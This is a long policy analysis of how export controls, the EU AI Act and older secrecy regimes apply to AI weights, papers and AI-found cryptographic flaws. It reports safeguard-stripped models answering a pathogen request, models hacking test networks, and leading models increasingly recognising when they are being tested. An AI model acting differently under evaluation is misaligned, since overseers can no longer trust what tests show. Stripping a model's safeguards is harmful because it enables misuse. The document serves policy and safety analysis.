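The proposed additions cover 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Cyber risks feature prominently, as Webster had expected. The banned group includes technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, while technology that uses AI to search for software flaws would need a licence. Models with more than two trillion parameters would also need one, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Parameters are the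 numbers a model learns in training, chiefly its weights.

The Chinese draft would not control technology that is already public, through open-source release or an academic paper. This exclusion is similar to the American one for published technology but narrower, since an American author can also publish for the first time without asking anyone. Under the Chinese draft, a company would need a licence to release a listed model, because the release itself would be an export of restricted technology.

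That licence would be automatic. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the government wanted to support open-source AI and that companies would be able to export more or less as soon as they filed. Chinese companies would also get automatic licences to run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there and do joint research with foreigners. The spokesperson did not say whether automatic licences could cover the banned technologies, but presumably they could not.

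An automatic licence places very little burden on a developer. It would give officials advance notice of each important release and a procedure for refusing one, neither of which Washington has for open weights. Officials could then tighten the policy later without inventing a new legal theory, as the Commerce Department did in June.

The spokesperson also said that, under the draft, letting foreign customers use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send the model questions) would not count as exporting it. Installing a lightweight version on a user's own device would not count either. Installing the full model on servers abroad would count, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. This test is close to the position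 American officials held before June 2026, and it is easier to apply than a rule based on each user's nationality.

The registration duty is already in force and will last until the revised list takes effect. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first enter the details on a ministry website, including exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The duty applies to three kinds of transaction, and the ministry can add others:

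- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing technology held in China for use abroad
- a change of ownership or control that puts the technology in foreign hands

The company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price, but it does not have to wait for approval.

It is unclear whether a developer has to register before publishing the weights of a new model above the threshold. Registration may be required because an open-source licence permits people abroad to use Chinese technology, and the exclusion covers only what is already public. But the form has a field for the recipient, and a public download has no particular recipient. A cautious company would probably ask the ministry first.

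China's Ministry of Commerce took comments on the list until 15 November. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so companies still have to register but do not yet need the new licences.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids the argument over exports because it applies whenever a company puts a model on the European market. Downloads and API access both count, even if the company is American or Chinese and charges nothing.

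Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed four main duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These companies must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training material.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties, presumably because anyone can inspect an open model. They must still meet the copyright duty and publish the training summary. Those based outside the EU are also exempt from appointing a representative there.

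An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it, and the provider publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The European Commission took the view in its July 2025 guidelines that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, limits it to research, or requires companies with very large numbers of users to get a separate licence.

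The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

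A provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. An open-source provider must do all this and also meet the documentation duties, but it does not need permission to publish.

From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that has published the weights can only remove its own copy and ask other websites to remove theirs, so the Act's strongest remedy works well only for hosted models.

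### Three thresholds and one model

The American and European thresholds are set in training operations, while the Chinese draft's is set in parameters, so the same model can be above one threshold and below another. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces it reads in training.

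Training a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on ten trillion pieces of text takes about 1.5 × 10^26 operations if the model uses every parameter for each piece, which is above all three thresholds. But many recent designs use only a small part of the model at once. If this one used 50 billion parameters for each piece of text, training would take about 3 × 10^24 operations. The model would still be on the Chinese list, but well below the American threshold and below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

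No threshold is obviously the right one. Parameters are easy to count once the weights are public, while outsiders usually have to estimate the amount of computation. Neither number measures what a model can do, and the American order of June 2026 used neither. Officials acted because of a demonstration. They can learn more about a particular danger that way, but developers cannot know in advance whether their models will be affected.

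The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | A scientific paper about a model | Downloadable weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence needed to publish, unless the work is classified or otherwise restricted | No licence needed to publish; the voluntary review reportedly leaves out American open-weight models | Voluntary review for the most capable closed American models; the government has also claimed power to require export licences |
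| China, in force | Secrecy law applies; technology already public is outside the registration duty | Registration may be necessary before the first release of a listed model | Domestic rules on content and security; use from abroad does not appear to require registration |
| China, draft list | Technology already public is excluded; first publication of listed technology is unclear | Automatic licence for open-sourcing restricted technology | No export licence for use through a website, app or API |
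| European Union | Outside the AI Act; export rules may apply to listed technology | Lighter duties for open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk; no permission needed | Full duties for general-purpose models, with more for systemic risk; no permission needed |

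## Who decides on publication when an AI makes the discovery?

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in two kinds of encryption. Anthropic published one set of findings. Anthropic and OpenAI reported another set to the US government and withheld the methods. As far as the public record shows, no law or order forced either decision.

The published findings concern post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, issued its first standards for them in 2024. The main standards depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. The withheld findings concern older methods that much of the internet still uses.

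### The week of 30 November

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind that the new standards use. An unreleased model had found the attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company first showed the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, and Bellovin joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. But Anthropic also said the attack had lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices.

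On Wednesday 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That night eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which is two sentences long and does not mention any discovery.

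Many readers reasonably assumed that the warning was about the lattice papers, and Otto (2026) connected the two in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, added to the alarm by writing that his company had been "briefed on something", as Tsai (2026) records in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Prince told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were affected. He then backed off and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

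On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, and that it affected algorithms in current use. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

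Later that day NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans to replace older encryption. It had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but did not say which older methods the private disclosures affected.

On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to their statement, which Anthropic posted, the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages, during which the price of bitcoin plunged.

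On Sunday Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much wider limits on the research itself.

### Confirmed facts, reports and guesses

| Question | Confirmed | Reported or inferred | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which encryption is weak? | Some methods in current use, but not the post-quantum standards | Elliptic curves that use 256-bit numbers | The names of the methods, how much weaker they are, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer |
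| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Nothing firm about anyone else | Whether the NSA or a foreign government already knew |
| Did the government stop the research? | It advised the two companies on disclosure | It asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | The terms, the length and any legal basis |
| What rules come next? | Nothing | Security clearances, and a first look at findings for the NSA | Whether the rules would be binding, and who would enforce them |

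The guess about elliptic curves comes mainly from the NSA's advice. The agency told operators to look for unapproved methods, including every elliptic curve except two of the larger ones, and accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". On SMBlog, Bellovin also inferred that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, since the agency still trusted RSA.

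The agency may have been repeating old policy when it listed these methods. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't say any of them have been weakened, and that none are approved for national security systems. But in an update to *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says that someone reliable told him that P-256, a very widely used curve, was broken. Cryptographers call a method broken if it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet use the attack to read messages. The inference is therefore plausible, but the public evidence for it is one anonymous source and an interpretation of the list.

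Whitehouse would not say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. If it runs on ordinary computers, a government with a big budget might be able to use it much sooner.

### The NSA's proposed limits

The evidence for the pauses and the proposed rules comes mainly from the two unnamed sources in the Reuters story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" on this research since October. Both said that Google's research had effectively stopped in November. The New York Times had reported on 3 December that Anthropic and OpenAI paused at the NSA's request.

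According to the Reuters sources, the NSA has shown AI companies a proposal with these elements:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking results first.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

The companies have said publicly that they are adding safeguards to both their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

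A clearance requirement would be much harder to impose. The government usually requires clearances for people who do sensitive work for it, and has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Officials also could not ordinarily classify a result that a company reached with its own money. The NSA could ask the companies to accept the terms by contract, or Congress could impose them by law. The reviews that the agency arranged with academics in the 1980s were voluntary and did not require authors to have clearances.

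The proposal would also divide AI companies' staff by nationality. The companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or give the work to Americans. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to look at it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast released the same day. He called encryption a special case and said officials had "correctly" decided that they should determine "who sees what when". The statement OpenAI had signed the day before was less deferential to the government, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

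### Does the secrecy help?

The best argument for withholding the methods is that replacing encryption is slow. A browser can update overnight, but a satellite or a piece of factory equipment may need new hardware. The NSA warned that organisations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could face costly replacements later. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migrations to take several more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If others can move at a similar speed, withholding the methods for a few months could prevent a good deal of harm.

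However, keeping the method secret only delays the decryption of messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. The damage depends on how long the contents stay sensitive. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people won't care by then who can see their shopping history.

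People who have to replace weak systems also need to know which ones are weak. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian criticises the government for not telling them. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade on the scale of the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Rushing costs more and can knock important systems offline. An organisation that knew the problem was limited to one family of curves could replace those first and take its time over the rest. If it had followed Prince's first advice, it would also have replaced RSA, which the NSA still accepts for now.

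The agencies have given only a partial answer. They say the danger is not immediate, and Whitehouse expected it to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of criminals. They have not explained why they could not name the affected methods. One possible reason is that naming them would show foreign code-breakers where to look, but this is a weak reason because cryptographers inferred P-256 from the advisory within hours. Official confirmation would still give code-breakers some certainty, but it would probably help defenders more, because many of them don't read cryptographers' blogs and won't act on a rumour.

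Withholding findings also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Cryptographers could read the lattice papers and judge for themselves that the attack was impractical. For the withheld findings, the public has only the word of two companies and two governments. Their word carries some weight because the companies found weaknesses separately. But Britain's confirmation is less independent than it sounds, because the centre heard about the discovery from the Americans. When Google withheld its quantum circuits, it published a zero-knowledge proof that outsiders could test, but Anthropic and OpenAI's statement offers nothing comparable.

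Checking matters here because the post-quantum methods meant to fix the problem are also new. Schneier was surprised by the advice to hurry towards them, since cryptographers have studied them for less time and AI might find more wrong with them. The companies' assurance that the withheld weaknesses don't affect the new standards answers part of this worry. But further AI research may still find weaknesses in those standards, and the lattice papers are a small warning of that. A common compromise is to use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to defeat both. The NSA's advice explains how to configure this, and Valsorda takes that as a sign of how urgent the agency thinks the change is.

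How long the secret can last depends on who else is looking. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, which suggests a capable model given the problem may well find them again. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Schneier thought that telling OpenAI's researchers to stop would help for a few months, until open models caught up. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause.

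These estimates are rough, and the people quoting them mostly oppose the restrictions. Even so, the estimates make a pause in research look worse than a delay in publishing one result. Withholding a known attack gives defenders time to move away from the weakness it exploits. Stopping the research keeps American defenders from learning about the next weakness, while foreign researchers can continue. The pause would make more sense if the companies' systems were so insecure that a thief could take each new result as soon as it appeared. The companies said they had tightened security, but nobody has publicly given the risk of theft as the reason for the pause.

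Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, its eavesdropping work gave it a motive to keep them quiet. There is no public evidence either way. It is also not public whether officials put the findings through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks is tilted towards secrecy. He would have NIST speak for the government and let briefed cryptographers talk publicly. That seems sensible, since NIST does not intercept communications, but the NSA would have to give up control over what NIST and the cryptographers say.

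### Can an AI's answer be controlled technology?

An AI company also makes a kind of publication decision each time its model answers a technical question. Rozenshtein argued that such an answer could be an export of controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* agrees, because the State Department's arms rules and the EAR both define controlled information by what it is useful for, regardless of who or what wrote it.

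The article describes a test that the Law Reform Institute ran with help from an expert who had classified items for the State Department. The testers asked public models from four American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that the arms rules would probably control, in at least one category of weapon. But nobody built anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong. The institute also kept the categories secret, which is understandable but means outsiders can't check its classifications.

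If such an answer goes to someone abroad, the company that runs the model is the most likely exporter, because the user is the recipient and the company decides who gets access and what filters to install. Civil penalties don't require intent, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

The company could reply that the model learned from public information, which is usually outside export control. That argument would hold for an answer that repeats a textbook. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and sending that answer to one customer does not make it public.

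In practice, a company can't apply these rules answer by answer. Deciding whether an item is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Blocking every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would make the model useless to many honest customers. Just Security wants the agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and consider what foreign models will answer anyway. This is more realistic than demanding that companies block every controlled fact. Cutting off foreigners altogether can go badly wrong. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA itself lost access to Mythos 5 after the June order on Anthropic's models.

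Once Anthropic and OpenAI decided to keep their cryptographic methods secret, they probably could no longer rely on export law's exclusion for fundamental research. If the methods count as controlled technology, showing them to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export, although publishing them openly would generally need no licence. Companies can manage this risk internally with logs, staff screening and limits on access, as universities and defence contractors already do.

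### Nuclear secrets without a human author

Publishing information doesn't exempt it from the Atomic Energy Act, so the same answer could be lawful under the EAR and still be Restricted Data. Under the born secret reading of the Act, a correct and previously unpublished bomb design would be secret as soon as a model produced it, even if the model had worked only from public papers. Morland also put his article together from public facts, and Warren still found secrets in it.

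The broader reading of the Act seems more likely to win on the wording, if the doctrine is constitutional at all. The definition doesn't mention an author, and an accurate design is just as dangerous without one. A narrower reading is still possible, because Congress wrote the Act with human scientists in mind and a court might hesitate to say that a computer can create a secret that no person knows.

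Punishing anyone would be harder. The Act's ban on disclosure requires "reason to believe" in harm, which a company may not have if it doesn't know what its model has produced for a customer. Repeated warnings from the government would weaken that defence. The customer may not know whether a design is right, since only someone with access to the real secrets can tell. If officials confirm that an answer is Restricted Data, they also tell its owner that it is right about something important.

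The formal procedure requires the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, which is far too slow for chatbots. No determination about an AI's answer appears to be public.

Companies and officials have instead tried to stop such answers from reaching users. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as questions about power stations or medicine. The filter classified 96 per cent of conversations correctly in early tests, and the company had begun using it on conversations with its models. Officials who know the secrets can thus help design the safeguard without having to rule on each answer.

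The filter works only while the model stays on the company's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can remove its safeguards, and no company sees the answer. On the government's reading, the Act could forbid that person to share a design they have no way to verify.

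## Which of these rules and norms carry over to AI?

People have argued since 2019 about which older rules suit AI. In February of that year, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

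### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought AI researchers had adopted the habits of software security without checking whether those habits suited AI. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

A publication helps an attacker only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. The same is true of a defender, who also needs a remedy that works and an affordable way of getting it to everyone at risk. Publication therefore matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. With AI, who these people are depends on what the developer releases. The ideas in a paper mostly help strong rivals, code helps less skilled people, and weights help anyone who could not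 afford to train the model.

Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because companies can patch them, but locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing nuclear engineering knowledge favours attackers even more, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

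Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was more like the locks. Criminals had recently used generated speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a voice they recognise. Attackers can also train their models to evade detection software. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security overall in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion does not by itself justify restricting publication.

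Much of the official concern in 2026 is instead about models that break into computers. These models exploit flaws in software, which people can patch, so this part of AI is closer to software security than the 2020 examples suggested. But a model can find flaws in many products at once, and each fix has to reach that product's users separately.

### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask a narrower question: how much does publishing a model's weights add to the danger that exists already? *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out their six steps, which amount to the following:

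1. Specify who might attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate that risk in a world without open models.
3. Check how well existing defences cope with it.
4. Show what releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In a 2026 test, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but scientists had already published an account of making the virus in 2002. To show marginal risk, Yoon would need evidence that the answer was correct and helped a novice more than the existing literature does.

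Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to 2024 was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added, partly because different studies had examined different steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools. It adds that testing has become harder because leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

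The test also has a weakness that better data would not fix. Every open release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of releases could add a great deal even if each one adds little. Shevlane and Dafoe partly avoid this by telling researchers to ask what the whole field should do and to ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. It seems right to count what is already public, since nobody can withdraw it, but not what a rival might publish next year, because that would let every developer use the others as an excuse.

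### How AI compares with the older fields

| | Older fields | AI papers | Open weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many parties hold it? | One alliance for the bomb in 1945; a few dozen public cryptographers around 1980; many laboratories in biology | Any reader | Anyone who downloads the file | The developer, unless someone steals the weights |
| How soon do others match it? | Two months for Google's quantum circuits; about three years for public-key encryption; four for the Soviet bomb | Varies; a skilled team can often rebuild a model from a paper | No need to, since copies are free | Open models follow within months |
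| Is a scarce material or skill also needed? | Fissile material for a bomb; laboratory skill for a virus; very little for finished attack code | Yes: computing power and engineers | Only enough hardware to run it | No, only an account |
| Do defenders gain from publication? | Hardly at all for bomb designs; a great deal for software flaws | Sometimes, though large companies may know already | Yes, they can adapt and run it privately | Yes, if the developer gives them access |
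| Can anyone repair the harm? | A patch repairs a flaw; nothing reverses a pandemic | Depends on the attack | People can patch their software, but nobody can recall the model | The developer can also change filters, ban users or withdraw the model |
| Does it work without expertise? | A printable gun file nearly does; a bomb design does not | No | Largely, once someone has installed it | Yes, within the developer's limits |

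Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Someone who reads a paper still needs a share of that capacity to train a model, whereas someone who downloads weights gets the result of training that another company has already paid for. Posting weights is therefore more like handing out enriched uranium than publishing a bomb design, except that recipients can copy the weights for free.

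Governments have a strong reason to treat papers and weights differently. Restricting papers would burden thousands of researchers, and the scarce input would still be the main barrier. A government can require changes to hosted models after release, so it has less need to decide everything in advance.

### What does a delay buy?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that open models take four to seven months to catch up with the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the range. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it did only about as well as a closed model from the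 previous November.

Newer figures are similar. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the gap at six to seven months on a cybersecurity index, but warned that some scores came from only a few tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability on 3 December and found that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

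Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, and three days later the American government treated it as too dangerous for any foreigner to use. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 148 days after the Mythos 5 release. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap in hacking skill had "broadly held". Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42.

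A gap of 148 days is long enough for one 90-day disclosure period and about eight weeks for users to install the patches. That could protect many browsers and phones, but few satellites or factory machines. The gap helps only if defenders use the stronger closed model during that time.

An average gap can also hide a sudden loss of protection. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. A defender who saw these results might have expected more time than the next version allowed.

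Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into it on every completed run. If the gap between open and closed models holds, an open model might do the same in the first half of 2027.

These estimates could be too short or too long. They start from a closed model's release, but the company may have had the model privately for months, and defenders would have longer if the company let them use it during that time. AISI also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

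It is also unclear how much damage follows when open models catch up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released the first Mythos openly in April. GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and Lambert saw little public evidence of harm more than a month after its weights appeared. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his prediction but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be too mild a word for an expensive period of repair. The wave does not settle the question, because a rise in disclosed flaws partly means that defenders are finding and fixing them.

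### Ban, licence or safe harbour

In July 2026 the American and Chinese governments were both considering limits on open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, while China weighed export restrictions. SiliconANGLE reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models.

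Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opposes prohibiting open weights. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signers sell the chips or cloud computing needed to run open models. Still, a hospital's security team may be unable to send its data to an outside company, and it can run an open model on the hospital's own computers.

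Few of the main participants openly want to ban all open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never advocated banning open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The participants disagree about models with dangerous capabilities, and about who should decide which models have them.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for a selective ban. Every powerful model would have to pass a safety review, and the government would outlaw those that failed. It would enforce the ban through websites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that rent out the computers to run them. Critics say criminals would download banned models elsewhere. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws.

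Making a model harder to find and run would reduce casual misuse, but it would do less to stop a foreign intelligence service with its own computers. The comparison with abuse images is also flawed, because those images have no defensive use. A ban on a strong hacking model would take it away from honest security teams first.

Khawam thinks export controls need chokepoints. File-hosting sites and cloud companies are plausible examples, but the best is the developer's own server, before anyone else has a copy of the model. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) also argue, in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. A licence for dangerous models would therefore need a clear exemption for people testing the models' safety.

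Others would drop export controls on models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the controls don't achieve their aims, and that firms providing access to a model are often best placed to prevent misuse. That is true of a firm that hosts a model for customers, but a person running a downloaded copy at home has no such provider. Lawfare notes that GLM-5.2 came out the day after the June order on Anthropic's models, with a promise of access without borders. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a release like that takes more than a day to prepare, but foreign customers could see that Washington could not switch off the open model.

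A third group wants the government to encourage safer open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an antitrust safe harbour so that leading laboratories could cooperate on security and on preventing the copying of their models. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He likens sharing the resulting safety methods with China to America's sharing of nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

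Both proposals could give ordinary businesses a safer model than the ones they download now, but they would do little about a hacker, who can still pick the most dangerous model available. The Manhattan Institute's plan addresses dangerous releases through independent evaluation, but only for companies that want the legal protection. Evaluators would also have no agreed standard for passing a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found none in common use in the EU, the United States, China or Britain.

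### One dangerous model under six sets of rules

Suppose an American company has trained a model that reliably breaks into well-defended test networks. No open model can do this yet, though the best closed ones can. The company used its own money and plans to post the weights for anyone to download. Current American rules would allow this, but each of the older approaches would treat the plan differently.

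One part of the nuclear approach, born secrecy, does not carry over to AI. If Congress extended it to hacking, the weights of a model that can hack would be secret as soon as training ended, and only people with clearances could use them. That would keep the weights offline, but it would also shut out most of the people who defend computers. Officials would struggle to define the category, because attackers and the programmers who repair flaws use the same skill to find them. The secret would not last either, because rival companies already have similar models and foreign ones are only months behind.

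Control of scarce materials carries over to AI with changes. Limits on advanced chips can slow the training of new models, and strict security can keep thieves from getting weights that took a great deal of computing to produce. But these controls have to work before release, because nobody can count the copies of a public file. So far they have left Chinese developers only months behind.

American policy on fundamental research carries over to AI papers as it stands, but to model weights only with a test like the Corson panel's four criteria of 1982. The policy would let the company post the weights at once, because it intends to publish and has signed nothing that prevents it. This works well for a paper, because most readers still have to turn its ideas into a system. It fails for the weights because it takes no account of what the file can do. The panel's criteria would serve better.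 This technology is moving quickly, has direct military uses and would soon help an adversary, so it meets the first three. The fourth, an early version of the marginal risk test, is whether an adversary could get it elsewhere. The company's model would probably meet that too, because no open model has these skills yet, but it would stop doing so once a Chinese company posted an equally capable one.

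The encryption rules would also permit the release. At most, the company would have to email the government the file's web address, and officials could not stop the release. That notice would come too late to be useful, since people start downloading a model immediately. If the company gave notice some weeks earlier and let officials test the model, they could at least warn the operators of vulnerable systems. With that change in timing, the freedom to publish and the notice requirement carry over to AI. The old limits on key length do not, because a similar cap on a model's size or training computation would also go out of date.

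The rule on ready-to-use gun files carries over to AI only in part. Its narrow definition of a ready-to-use file carries over, with an added test for dangerous skills, but its control of files after release does not. If officials kept a model's weights under export control after release, the company could still publish a paper, and could offer the weights to Americans if it kept foreigners out. But this would burden the model's many lawful uses, and it would achieve little once other sites had copies, as they soon did of the Liberator gun files.

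Under the pathogen approach, officials would review an AI project before training began. But the current ban works through federal money, so it would not cover a developer that takes none, and nobody can fully predict what a model will learn. The policy also requires scientists who get an unexpectedly dangerous result to stop work and report it within 24 hours, and this rule suits AI better. A developer could test its model at intervals during training, then stop and report any such result, though a law or a contract would be needed to bind a private developer.

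The tiered access that Microsoft's researchers arranged for their protein designs also carries over, with changes. Vetted defenders could use a company's model on its own servers without receiving a copy. Just Security proposes something similar for the riskiest models, but points out that researchers need all of a model's components. Giving the weights to a few institutes would meet that need, but the weights could then leak from those institutes. The weakest point of this approach is the one that defeated the bird flu board in 2012. A committee cannot quickly vet everyone if thousands of hospitals and utilities have a good reason to want access.

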